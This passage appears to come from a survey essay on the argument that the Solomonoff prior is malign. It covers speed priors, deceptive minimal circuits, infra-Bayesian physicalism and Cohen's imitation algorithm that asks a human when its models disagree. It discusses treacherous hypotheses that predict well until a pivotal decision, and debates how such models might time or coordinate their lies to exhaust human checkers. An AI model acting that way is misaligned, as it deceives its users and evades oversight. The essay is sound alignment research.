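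Chernov and colleagues prove that an error of this size can occur without any agents. Suppose the true sequence is l zeros followed by ones forever. Someone who has seen exactly l zeros can describe the true sequence in a few bits, as "this many zeros, then ones". Yet the prior gives the first 1 a probability of at most about 2^-K(l). They also prove a finer bound that need not grow with the number of observations, but the description it relies on can't use the length of the record in this way.

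### Do dangerous moments run out?

Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* gives another reason to expect the agents' influence to fade. A theory in which Adversaria simulates Predictoria also has to specify when Adversaria will intervene. Wyeth assumes that the pivotal moments, when Adversaria would want to intervene, have short descriptions. Only a limited number of moments can, so pivotal moments eventually become rare, and Predictoria should learn that it isn't in this kind of simulation.

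At most about a million descriptions are shorter than 20 bits, so they can single out at most about a million moments. The first 35,000 years contain about 10^12 seconds, so these moments are no more than one second in a million.

Wyeth doesn't think this answers Christiano, because the complexity of a moment grows very slowly with time. A century contains about three billion seconds, so picking out any one of them takes about 32 bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. Agents with a 162-bit lead could specify any second of the century and still hold nearly all the weight. They may need even fewer bits, because they can recognise an important decision from its content instead of specifying its date.

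Hutter's results on single predictions support the same conclusion. He proves that the probability of a wrong symbol at step n is at least 2^-K(n) and at most 2^(2L − K(n)), up to constant factors, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that outputs n and L is the length of the shortest program for the data up to that step. After a long run of ones, L is small, and a different symbol becomes improbable at most steps. But if L is 1,000 bits, the upper bound is above one, and therefore useless, until K(n) exceeds 2,000 bits, which can't happen until n has about 600 digits.

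Hutter admits it looks odd that the prior's predictions are less confident at steps with short descriptions, such as round numbers. But he doesn't find this completely absurd, since people anticipated major software problems on 1 January 2000. He adds that we often don't know exactly when a sequence began, and that averaging over the possible starting points smooths out these drops in confidence.

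Dai argues that simulators don't run out of chances to intervene, because they can keep restarting their copies from an undisturbed history. Even if Predictoria has observed normal physics for 1,000 years, so has each new copy, and the first intervention in that copy may come tomorrow. Dai concludes that the copies' combined weight doesn't fall relative to the real planet's.

If this means that Predictoria can go on expecting interventions at the same rate forever, the log-loss bound contradicts it. Dai assumes that Predictoria is deterministic, so a program of some fixed length predicts all its data. Suppose the program is 1,000 bits long, which limits the total loss to 1,000 bits. If the prior gives an intervention an even chance at each pivotal moment and none occurs, each moment adds one bit to the loss, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. If the prior gives each intervention a 1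 per cent chance, it can happen at most about 69,000 times.

Restarting can therefore delay the decline in the simulators' influence but can't prevent it. The delay may still be long. If Predictoria makes one pivotal decision a year, the bound would allow it to expect an intervention with a 50% chance each year for 1,000 years, and in that time it might do a great deal to please simulators who don't exist.

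## Can a different prior keep such hypotheses small?

The accuracy bounds limit how long simulated agents can mislead a predictor, but they don't limit the agents' starting weight. A different prior could reduce that weight. An obvious first step is to penalise running time, since the Solomonoff prior ignores it and the agents' programs have to compute a whole civilisation before they print anything useful.

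### Charging for running time

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber defined a speed prior, which penalises a program's running time as well as its length. He wanted the outputs that take more than t steps to compute to have a total probability inversely proportional to t. His definition uses a procedure that runs every program in phases, each about twice as long as the one before. In phase i, a program of n bits gets 2^(i−n) steps. Each phase has half the weight of the previous one, so programs that finish late contribute little.

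Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, propose a variant with a simpler formula:

S(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) / t(p, x) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. Doubling the running time halves the weight, just as an extra bit of length does. A program's total penalty is therefore its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's original prior has the same formula up to a constant factor, except that the length counts twice.

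The earlier bit budget compared a direct program of 10,400 bits with an agents' program of 10,238 bits. The table below adds a local model, a program that describes the camera and its surroundings without computing the rest of the universe. The running times and the local model's length are invented.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Length + log₂ steps | Twice length + log₂ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
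| Local model | 10,600 | 10^15 | 10,650 | 21,250 |
| Direct program | 10,400 | 10^120 | 10,799 | 21,199 |
| Simulated agents | 10,238 | 10^130 | 10,670 | 20,908 |

Under the Solomonoff prior, the agents' program leads the local model by 362 bits, but under the variant, the local model leads by 20 bits. The agents' program still leads the direct program by 129 bits. Both compute a universe, and although the agents' program takes ten billion times as long, this reduces its lead by only 33 bits. It would have to take about 6 × 10^48 times as long as the direct program to lose its original 162-bit lead. In Schmidhuber's version, differences in program length count double, and the agents' shorter program leads both rivals by hundreds of bits.

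The result also depends on the length of the local model. A program that computes cosmic history can start from a simple initial state, whereas a local model has to describe a complicated room or planet directly. If that description took 11,000 bits, the hypothesis about agents would be favored under the variant too, by 380 bits. Any extra log loss from the local model's cruder forecasts would also count against the local model.

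*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* reaches a similarly qualified conclusion. The agents have to evolve, take control of their world, discover its laws and simulate other worlds. This takes time, so faster programs might outweigh them. But a world that produced agents very quickly might still dominate.

More data reduce the weight of only some slow programs. Filan and colleagues prove that if one program prints the first n bits of the data within f(n) steps, then programs whose running times grow faster than f(n) eventually lose all their weight. A program that always takes ten billion times as long as its rival loses only 33 bits, however much data the user collects.

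The penalty also weakens the accuracy guarantee. If a program can compute a sequence in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the variant makes at most a constant multiple of log n errors in n predictions. Solomonoff induction's error limit doesn't grow with n, and it also covers sequences that take far longer to compute. The speed prior may fail to learn the process behind a user's data if that process is slow.

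In return, a computer can calculate the prior to any desired accuracy. Filan and colleagues give methods that take exponential time for Schmidhuber's version and doubly exponential time for their own. They also prove that neither version has a polynomial-time method that works for all data. Their proof again uses a sequence that always continues with the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability.

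### Reasoning about a civilisation without computing it

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives a reason to doubt that a speed prior would work even against very slow civilisations. In its example, people give a predictor some sensor readings and ask it what a person will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room. A hypothesis in which aliens control the answer could contain a method of abstract reasoning that estimates how probable alien control is and what the aliens would want, without computing the aliens' universe. Such a program could be both short and fast.

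A reader asked how the reasoner could know which bits the aliens would send without simulating them, and why this hypothesis would ever outweigh one in which nobody interferes. Matolcsi's story about the oracle partly answers the first question. In it, a rough estimate that simulators prefer surrender was enough to change the forecast, and nobody had to predict a message bit by bit.

A program that contains a general reasoner gains weight only if it predicts the sensor readings well, and an assumption that aliens exist doesn't improve its predictions until the aliens interfere. But if general reasoning is the fastest way for a short program to predict people, this program could gain weight for that reason, and its assumption about aliens would gain weight too.

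### Charging for every gate

The speed prior's penalty is mild because it grows only with the logarithm of the running time. If the penalty were one bit per step, a program that took 10^130 steps would have a penalty of 10^130 bits instead of 432. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* reports Christiano's view that neural networks without weight sharing are probably safe for a similar reason. Every step of computation in such a network needs its own parameters, so extra reasoning makes the network harder to specify.

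Christiano turned this into a cleaner mathematical question in *Open question* (2018). He asks whether the smallest circuit (a network of logic gates without loops) that solves a problem could contain a "daemon". He uses this word for an agent that performs well for its own reasons and may stop doing so when circumstances change.

He suspected it couldn't. If a daemon works out whether it should predict well and concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and just predict well, with no way of deciding otherwise later. However, the useful calculations might be so entangled with the daemon's reasoning that no efficient procedure could separate them. A proof would then have to show that a smaller circuit exists without showing how to build it.

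Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues that the smallest circuit can produce deceptive behaviour by searching for another program. His construction has four steps:

1. Take a varied set of tasks for which the smallest successful circuit first searches for a policy and then runs it. For example, each task might supply some labelled images and ask for the label of a new one.
2. Suppose that on one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
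3. Combine the tasks into a single task that begins by picking one of them at random and then stays with it.
4. A circuit reaches a given average score on the combined task exactly when it reaches that average on the original set. The same circuit is therefore the smallest for both, and it behaves deceptively when the combined task picks the bad case.

The construction works because minimising the size of the whole circuit doesn't minimise the size of the policy that the circuit finds. Looking for the simplest policy that works may take less computation than looking for the fastest one. The inner search can then favour simplicity, which is the preference that Christiano's original argument relies on. Hubinger calls the missing property "forwarding the guarantee", because a safe selection rule would have to make the programs it selects use the same rule.

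One commenter pointed out that the proof uses no special property of search or deception. It shows that if the smallest circuit for some set of tasks behaves deceptively on one of them, then the smallest circuit for some single task is also deceptive. The converse is trivial, because a set can contain just one task. So the proof shows that two open questions are equivalent, and Hubinger's answer depends on whether tasks like those in the first two steps exist.

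Another commenter doubted that they do, because a circuit with the right policy already built in shouldn't need to search for it. People train image classifiers because they can't write the best classifier directly, but the smallest circuit is the best one that exists, whether or not anybody could find it. Hubinger replied that built-in answers take up more space as the number of tasks grows. If each answer takes 1,000 gates and a learning procedure takes 10 million, the learning procedure is smaller once there are more than 10,000 tasks. The commenter agreed that a table of answers would eventually become too large, but still expected a collection of good shortcuts to beat a search.

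Even if Hubinger is right, the danger differs from the one in Christiano's original argument. The circuit has to run any policy it finds, so the gates for running it count towards the circuit's size. A policy that computed billions of years of alien history would make the circuit far too large. The remaining danger would be a small agent that reasons about its situation but doesn't come from a simulated civilisation.

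### Hiding the reference machine

The anthropic update depends on the agents knowing which universal machine their target uses. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests using very precise details of the target's history to choose the machine at random. Simulated agents would then have to reproduce that history to learn which machine the target had chosen.

Agents who don't know the machine can't concentrate on the users whose machines favour them. By Xu's earlier estimates, they would lose 20 to 30 bits and keep only the 10 bits they gain by concentrating on important decisions.

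The agents led by 162 bits in the bit budget, so losing 30 would leave them far ahead. But the budget also used the language in which their world has its shortest description. If the user's history selected a language where the Game of Life takes hundreds of bits more, the direct program would win easily, provided that its own length stayed about the same. The inhabitants of a world that is simple to describe in that language wouldn't know in advance that this user was a good target.

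Xu identifies two assumptions behind the proposal. The first is that precise histories are hard to simulate, which may not be true for every universe. Dai's Adversaria, for example, builds exact copies of Predictoria, which would include the details that select the machine. The second is that the civilisations trying to influence the prior can't coordinate. If they could agree on a common aim, each could send the same message, and it would no longer matter which of them the user's machine favoured.

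### Giving the predictor the same update

One could give the anthropic update to the predictor instead of taking it away from the agents. Naturalised induction would do this by considering only the places where a predictor like this one is running. The direct program would then no longer need any bits to distinguish the user's computer from stars and dust.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* argues that aliens could still influence such a predictor by making copies that outnumber it, as in the Arbital article. The aliens would guess what data the predictor has received and feed the copies that data followed by a manipulative message. The user's predictor would then expect the same message.

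Giving no weight to simulated Earths wouldn't be enough, because the aliens could use real planets, as Dai's Adversaria does. The essay calls these planets zoos, and a predictor would still have to consider them.

The essay next considers giving more weight to predictors whose decisions affect more of the universe. If a natural Earth affects a million times as much as a zoo, it gets as much weight as a million zoos. But before the predictor had learned anything about the universe, the designers would have to specify which parts of it matter. Aliens could exploit a mistake by giving each zoo access to a worthless region that the designers' formula overrated. The essay expresses pessimism about getting the formula right and reports that Christiano was pessimistic too.

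A commenter replied that an agent with the right goals doesn't need a separate formula, since it already knows which outcomes matter. As in the discussion of Mu and the mumans, this doesn't help an agent that is still learning its goals. The commenter also proposed letting hypotheses refer to the AI's own source code while adding almost nothing to their description length. A short instruction to find the place where this code runs could then replace a long description of one computer. This was meant to bring the true hypothesis into roughly the same range of probability as the hostile ones, so that another method could handle the remaining disagreement.

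### Hypotheses that need no bridge rule

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed this idea into a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy explained in an interview with Daniel Filan, *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). She had attributed the simulators' advantage to the bridge rule. The new theory describes the world from no particular observer's point of view, and the agent must then work out where it is in that world.

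To show what goes wrong with ordinary hypotheses, she describes an AI whose camera someone covers with a towel. The AI might suppose that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels go black. This exception takes very few bits to state in terms of the AI's own data, but it is highly contrived in terms of physics, because the description would have to single out one camera among all the objects in the universe and make the laws depend on it.

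A physicalist hypothesis describes the history of the physical world, the outputs of all possible programs, and how the two are connected. This connection determines which programs the world runs. To test whether the world runs a certain program, the agent compares what the hypothesis implies about the physical world if the program outputs 0 with what it implies if the program outputs 1. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the world runs the program; otherwise, there is no reason to think it does.

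The agent applies this test to its own source code. For example, to find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, it considers the program made up of its own code with a red room as the input, and imagines that this program decides to raise the left hand or the right. If the choice would change the physical world, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The hypothesis needs no extra instructions to connect the world to the agent's camera.

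In the bit budget, 10,000 of the direct program's 10,400 bits point to the camera. If those bits aren't counted, only the 400 bits for the laws and initial state remain. A world with simulators might still have simpler laws, but its description can be at most 400 bits shorter, since no description can be shorter than zero bits. Simulators can no longer save thousands of bits by writing the data somewhere easy to read.

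In Kosoy's theory, the number of copies also stops mattering. She argues that nobody can say in general how many copies of a program are running. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, but it is unclear how to count one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors. In her theory, a world either runs the agent's code on a given input or doesn't, and running it more than once adds nothing. Adversaria would therefore gain no weight by building a trillion identical copies of Predictoria instead of one.

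The "infra-Bayesian" part deals with worlds that the agent can't model completely, such as a world that contains the agent itself. The agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of one, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. For example, the even-numbered bits of a sequence might follow a rule, while the predictor knows nothing about the odd-numbered bits. If it wrongly treats the odd-numbered bits as fair coin tosses, it may fail to learn even the rule. With a set of distributions, it doesn't have to assume anything about the odd-numbered bits.

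Under the theory, an agent can never be sure that a program isn't running, because a more detailed description of the world might reveal that it is. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it can't usefully prefer that a program not run. It must therefore count each additional running program as an improvement or as neutral. Someone who wants less suffering doesn't have goals like this. Kosoy calls this restriction on goals the weirdest and most controversial part of the theory, and told Filan that she and Appel don't have a good understanding of how to think about it.

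### Is removing the bridge rule enough?

Kosoy claims that physicalism removes the astronomical advantage of malign hypotheses, though it doesn't eliminate all of them. She also conjectures, without proof, that two physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree. This would rule out cases where an AI concludes that it is in a simulation while its user, who has the same evidence from another viewpoint, doesn't.

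Christiano accepted that eliminating bridge rules removes one of the agents' advantages, but he didn't think it solved the problem. In the discussion under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy suggested that without the astronomical advantage, an AI could protect itself by acting only when its hypotheses agree. Christiano replied that this fails if malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999 per cent of the probability. For the safeguard to work, the true hypothesis has to be within about 30 bits of them, and he doubted that treating the AI as part of the world would achieve this. In the bit budget, a world with simulators could be up to 400 bits shorter even without bridge rules, so his concern applies there.

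Kosoy asked what advantage would be left, since a malign hypothesis doesn't explain the laws of physics any better than the true one. Christiano's main worry was that simulators also gain by concentrating on influential decisions. He thought the only hope of ruling out malign hypotheses was to change how the agent uses induction. The agent would choose actions by their expected effect on what it values, and use Solomonoff induction only to work out how its decisions are connected with those effects. Malign hypotheses could then dominate its beliefs about its own future experiences without dominating its judgement of what matters. He warned that the problem would return if the agent had to learn its values by applying Solomonoff induction to its experiences.

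He also objected that a predictor makes poor use of its computing power if it finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself, because it could have used that power to be as smart itself. Deleting the malign hypotheses would leave it even less capable. Kosoy answered that the predictor only reasons about the attackers, so it doesn't need to use computing power to run them.

Another commenter doubted that programmers would have enough control over an AI to choose what kind of hypotheses it uses. Human genes don't seem to specify a particular bridge rule, and whatever people have instead probably emerges from learning. Kosoy replied that programmers do have control, because they write specific code that works for some hypotheses and not for others.

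She thinks an ordinary agent might also learn physicalism on its own by finding a hypothesis that contains a physicalist reasoner. AIXI can't do this because it isn't computable and so has no finite source code for the reasoner to look for. For other agents, the discovery might only replace one danger with another, because the reasoner inside the hypothesis would have its own goals, which might conflict with those of the agent using its predictions.

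### Universes that include the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) starts from AIXI and takes a different approach to putting the agent inside its hypotheses. AIXI isn't computable, so its hypotheses exclude any environment that contains another AIXI. In the new theory, each hypothesis is a "universe" that predicts the agent's actions as well as its observations, and the agent begins with a Solomonoff prior over these universes. The paper uses reflective oracles so that the hypotheses include universes containing such agents. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge on the truth even when other agents are predicting its behaviour.

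This supplies much of what Wentworth wanted from a better treatment of reflection, but it doesn't remove the simulators' advantage. A universe in this theory is a probability distribution over one agent's sequence of actions and observations. A program that computes a physical world therefore still needs a bridge rule to locate the agent and translate events into that sequence, and the rule adds to the program's length. Simulated agents could output the right actions and observations until the decision they wanted to distort. Long-run convergence doesn't rule out one disastrous error, just as in ordinary Solomonoff induction.

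The theory does change how an agent might respond to simulators. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their prior links an agent's behaviour to its beliefs about the rest of the universe, because universes containing similar agents have shorter descriptions. Two identical agents can therefore cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They can cooperate because each takes its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. An agent that reasoned this way could take its refusal to obey simulators as evidence that its simulated copies would also refuse, which would give the simulators less reason to run them.

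## Can the predictions be used safely while such hypotheses remain?

None of the proposed priors removes every hostile hypothesis, so some researchers leave the prior alone and change how a machine uses its predictions. A hostile hypothesis that predicts accurately until an important decision can influence that decision only if its predictions then differ from those of the correct hypothesis. A machine that compared its leading hypotheses before acting could detect the difference and ask a person what to do.

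### Acting only on agreement

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm. (Michael Cohen is the researcher who argued that simulated agents could never learn their output rule.) The algorithm imitates a person, the demonstrator, in a world that never restarts. At each step, the machine either chooses an action itself or asks the demonstrator to choose. Its hypotheses are models of the demonstrator, and shorter programs can start with more weight, as in the Solomonoff prior. Each step works as follows:

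1. Rank the models by their current weight, which depends on how well they have predicted the demonstrator's own choices.
2. Keep each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. Use what remains as the probability of asking the demonstrator.

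Suppose the demonstrator is an engineer who approves or rejects designs, and the machine has kept two models of her. One model gives a 70 per cent probability that she will approve a given design, and the other gives 60 per cent. The machine approves the design with 60 per cent probability, rejects it with 30 per cent, and asks her with the remaining 10 per cent.

Suppose that a hostile model has a million times the weight of the honest one. It has always predicted the engineer correctly, but today it predicts that she will approve a dangerous design, while the honest model predicts that she will reject it. A weighted average of the two would predict approval with near certainty. If α is below one in a million, the machine keeps both models, finds that the lowest probability they give each action is zero, and asks the engineer. She rejects the design, and her answer eliminates the hostile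 model. The machine learns the truth before acting, whereas the user in the earlier example of a 20-bit lie learned it only after acting on the false prediction.

As long as the true model is among those kept, the machine never chooses an action itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If the demonstrator would take an action with probability p and the machine asks the demonstrator with probability q, the action's total probability is at most p + qp, or (1 + q)p. The machine therefore takes no action that the demonstrator would never take. But the factors of 1 + q multiply over time. With a 10 per cent chance of asking at each of 100 steps, their product is nearly 14,000, so a good guarantee also requires the machine to ask less and less often.

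### What the theorems assume

Cohen and colleagues assume that the machine's list of models includes the true one. They prove that if this model has prior weight w, the machine always keeps it with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, this probability is at least 99 per cent.

They also prove a bound on queries. Let q(t) be the probability of asking at step t, and let A be the number of possible actions. Then

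expected sum of q(t)³ over all steps ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

The machine's questions may continue forever, but they must become rarer. If q(t) were 1/√t, for example, the sum of the cubes would be only about 2.6, although there would be about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and they would never stop.

With two actions and the weights above, the bound is about 5 × 10^31, far too large to be useful. Another theorem shows that events which are extremely unlikely when the demonstrator acts remain unlikely when the machine does. With the same numbers, it is uninformative even for a single step unless the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below about one in 10^16,000,000,000. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds depend too heavily on w and α, and they don't know whether better ones are possible.

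The algorithm does much better in the paper's toy example, where it learns to recommend restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million models of the agent it imitates. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client left. Clients make requests in about three eighths of the steps, so the algorithm asked about roughly 4 per cent of requests. However, the example included no models that predict well until a strategically chosen moment and then give misleading predictions.

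Safety depends on the choice of α. The forum writer Koen Holtman imagined 10 billion models with equal weight and an α of one in 10,000. The machine then keeps only 10,000 models, and the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. If the kept models have all predicted the demonstrator correctly so far and now all predict the same action, one that kills the demonstrator, the machine finds no disagreement and takes that action without asking. Its later questions get no answer, and it eventually learns to do nothing. With α below one in 10 billion, it would have kept every model and asked in time. But to set α, a programmer has to estimate the true model's weight, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for this.

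The strongest theorems also assume that the world responds the same way whether the machine or the demonstrator chooses an action. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that the two choices are physically different events, and that an attacker might exploit the difference. She added that running a hypothesis might do harm through physical side effects rather than through its predictions. The best protection she knew of was homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it.

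Finally, the machine learns what the demonstrator would do, which may be a mistake. An engineer who doesn't know that a new device will explode may approve it, and a perfect imitation of her may approve it too.

### How many questions would it take?

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), Cohen presented the method as a way to limit what hostile hypotheses could do. The inner alignment problem is the danger that a learning process will select a program with aims of its own. Paul Christiano replied that the method might need an impossible number of questions.

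His example has N models, one of them honest, and N risky decisions. At one unknown decision, all the bad models predict the same disastrous action. At each of the others, one bad model predicts a wrong action and the rest of the models predict the right one. If N is 1,000, the models split 999 to 1 at every decision, so the machine can't tell whether the one that differs is the honest one and has to ask about all 1,000 decisions. The number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w, so it doubles with every bit added to the honest model's length.

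Cohen agreed that the number of questions could be this large and noted that his proven bound was worse. But he expected most wrong models to fail early. If the machine's first observation were a paragraph of text, he thought, at least half the models with more weight than the true one would have predicted something else. As long as each answer eliminates a fixed fraction of the rivals, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. For example, halving a million rivals 20 times leaves about one. After that, Cohen thought, the number would depend on the ratio of the treacherous models' weight to the honest model's.

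Kosoy sketched a rule that makes this precise for a person whose choices are predictable and always either 0 or 1. The rule assumes that hostile hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε and that the true hypothesis has a weight of at least δ. The machine discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ. It then gives an answer only if the hypotheses that predict it outweigh those that predict the other answer by more than ε, or if all the remaining hypotheses agree. Even if all the hostile hypotheses support the winning answer, removing them wouldn't change the result.

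While the surviving hypotheses weigh much more than ε, the machine asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half the weight. Later, each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more. The total is therefore roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. If ε is one in 1,000 and δ is one in a million, the machine asks about 10 questions in the first stage and at most about 1,000 in the second.

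Christiano accepted that this solved the problem for predictable people. But if the demonstrator's choices are partly random, hostile hypotheses can shift the probabilities slightly without making a clear error. In that case, he expected the number of questions to grow with the square of ε/δ, which would raise it from 1,000 to a million in the example.

Christiano also doubted that ε/δ would be small, and thought there was a significant chance it would be 2^100 or more. Answering 2^100 questions at a billion a second would take a person about 40 trillion years. He argued that models might be a trillion bits long, so it wouldn't be surprising if the honest one needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one. Cohen guessed that the honest model would be shorter, because a treacherous model has to both compute the right answer and decide when to betray the user. Christiano replied that one part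 of a program can take more bits to specify than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

### Do hostile models lie at the same time?

Even if treacherous models have much more weight than the honest one, exposing them may not take many questions. Cohen pointed out that a single treacherous model with n times the honest model's weight takes only one question to expose. Christiano answered that if one such model is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, there should be about 2^100 treacherous models that are also shorter, because one can add bits to the first. This objection holds only if the added bits change when the models lie. If the bits are unused, the new models are copies that lie at the same moment, and one question removes them all.

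In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen argued that many treacherous models would choose the same few moments, when a false prediction could do the most damage. Spreading their lies out would exhaust the people who answer the machine's questions, but a model gains nothing by lying early to help exhaust them. Christiano replied that a competent model would avoid a moment when so many others were lying that the machine was almost certain to ask people for the answer. If people will answer only a billion questions and there are two billion such models, at least one of the two billion best opportunities for treachery has at least a 50% chance of going unchecked. A competent model will do at least as well as it would by using that opportunity.

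Cohen didn't see how this applied to his algorithm, because it doesn't fix in advance which moments to check. It asks a person whenever the models it has kept disagree, so it catches a deliberately wrong prediction whenever one comes. A model that waits before giving one can succeed only if people tire of answering and raise α. He therefore cared about the long-run proportion of steps that require a question, not the total number of questions.

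Evan Hubinger thought the treacherous models might coordinate and wait until the true model dropped out of the kept set. Cohen answered that a low enough α would prevent this, and that each model could benefit from the others holding back without doing so itself. Another participant noted that models with partly similar goals might cooperate anyway, since each could prefer another's success to all of them failing. Cohen thought few models would care enough about each other's success for this to matter.

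Cohen's reply works if people can keep answering the machine's queries for as long as necessary. Christiano raised two other practical difficulties. The machine might have to run a vast number of hypotheses where an ordinary system runs one, and many well-behaved systems might all pause for human input at the same time, perhaps in an emergency.

### Why about thirty bits?

Cohen's algorithm shows why Christiano, in the discussion under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, wanted the true hypothesis to be within about 30 bits (a factor of about a billion) of the malign ones as a group. The algorithm can keep at most 1/α models, because the nth-ranked model can't have more than 1/n of the combined weight of the top n. If the true hypothesis has a billionth of the weight, α must be a billionth or less to keep it, and the algorithm may then also have to keep about a billion rivals. The table assumes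 that each rival forces one question and that someone answers one question a second.

| Lead of the malign hypotheses | Share of the true hypothesis | Rivals the machine may have to keep | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | One in 1,000 | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 20 bits | One in a million | 1 million | 12 days |
| 30 bits | One in a billion | 1 billion | 34 years |
| 40 bits | One in a trillion | 1 trillion | 35,000 years |
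| 162 bits | One in 6 × 10^48 | 6 × 10^48 | 2 × 10^41 years |

The last row uses the lead from the earlier bit budget. A programmer could raise α to save time, but the machine would then discard the true hypothesis and act on the false prediction that the remaining ones agreed on. Thirty bits isn't an exact limit, and a few hostile hypotheses with a much larger lead would take only a few questions to rule out. But the machine would still have to find the true hypothesis among all the others of similar weight.

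Christiano preferred to make the predictor as good at reasoning as the attackers inside its hypotheses, rather than rely on a better prior. If the attackers gain weight by simulating only situations where decisions matter, the predictor should account for this too, and treat its own decision as more important in case it is in one of those situations.

### Betting on the world that matters

Matolcsi similarly advised the humans with the oracle to give more weight to the real world because their decision matters more there. This works only if the real decision matters more than the simulated one by a factor greater than the odds against being in the real world. If the simulations have a 30-bit lead, the real decision has to matter about a billion times as much, and with a 162-bit lead, about 6 × 10^48 times as much.

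Bounded utility, which protects an agent from Pascal's mugger, makes such ratios harder to reach. Suppose that all outcomes have a utility between 0 and 1, and that a simulated decision can change utility by a thousandth. A real decision can then matter at most 1,000 times as much, so a 10-bit lead for the simulation hypothesis is enough to cancel the difference. An agent that cares only about its own rewards, as AIXI does, may have no reason to favour the real world, since a simulator can supply the same rewards.

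Another reply is that the agent should refuse to do what simulators want, so that they have no motive to simulate it. Suppose a simulation uses one unit of the simulators' resources and they gain 100 units if the agent obeys. They will run it only if they think the agent is more than 1 per cent likely to obey. If they can predict that the agent will refuse, they won't run it, and the agent will rarely be in such a simulation.

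A policy of refusal works better against demands than against lies. The simulated agents in Christiano's argument make no demands, so the user could apply the policy to them only by knowing which predictions to distrust.

Two participants in a forum discussion disagreed about whether any decision theory could solve this. One argued that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can choose, and that a malign hypothesis looks to the agent like any other belief, such as the belief that most of its available actions will end in disaster. The other replied that the agent should consider how probable the simulation would be if the agent ignored the simulators. That probability is zero if the simulators run simulations only to influence the agent. But nobody has worked out how to calculate with suppositions of this kind, and the second participant didn't offer a formal version of the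 idea.

### Learning values from the same predictions

An agent that is still learning its values can't yet tell which world matters most. Like the AI that watched the mumans, it may get its values from the simulators.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes an extreme case, which Christiano had suggested as a last resort for a desperate humanity. People would use the prior to construct a utility function that would control the entire future. Simulated agents would have a strong motive to influence such an important decision, so the utility function would probably represent their values. If civilisations in different worlds can trade, the utility function might still include some fraction of human values.

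The machine could prevent some of these errors by asking questions. If two hypotheses match on everything a person has done but differ on whether she wants a forest cleared, the machine can ask her. But she can't tell it what she would want after 1,000 years of reflection, and hostile hypotheses could differ from the others only on questions like that.

### Declining to follow the argument

One commenter under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* doubted that a sensible reasoner would act on such abstruse arguments. Kosoy's Holy One abandons the wizards for the simulators because it wants to help whoever summoned it. The commenter thought a humanlike mind would have learned several goals from experience, such as helping the wizard El'Azar, helping its summoner and saving the world. Normally the same action serves all of these goals. If an abstract argument made them conflict, the commenter expected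 that the mind would tend to follow the more vivid goal of helping the wizard in front of it.

The commenter wanted a stronger guarantee that an AI would notice when its goals conflict and keep looking for a plan that satisfies all of them, or else stop and let a person decide. Kosoy answered that this was much like requiring hypotheses to agree. An AI that stops for every slight conflict will never do anything. If it tolerates small conflicts, the malign hypotheses will dominate, because they are astronomically more probable for a reasoner that needs a bridge rule to explain its own observations.

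The commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95 per cent confident in any argument from metacosmology, given the doubt about whether anyone should reason this way at all. If an AI had the same doubt, it would leave at least 5 per cent of its probability on ordinary hypotheses. The malign ones could then lead by at most a little more than four bits, well within the 30-bit limit. But the Solomonoff prior doesn't include this doubt, so a programmer would have to add it and decide which hypotheses count as ordinary.

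The commenter also suggested training an AI to dislike revising its whole picture of the world because of arguments about observers and simulations. When such reasoning seemed useful, the AI would be both drawn and averse to it, and would stop to ask. The commenter conceded that this might not be enough for a superintelligence, but thought it might be for a less powerful AI that helps people build one. Kosoy could imagine training an AI against this kind of reasoning, but said it wouldn't be trivial.

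The proposal applies only to an AI that reaches its beliefs about simulators by reasoning, because it relies on the AI declining to follow an argument. Solomonoff induction can give nearly all its weight to simulated agents without using any such argument.

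## Do computable approximations and trained networks inherit the problem?

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so a real machine can at best approximate it. An approximation might lose the accuracy guarantees, the exposure to simulated agents, or both. Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that approximations lose a property the prior's defenders rely on.

### Approximations that never agree

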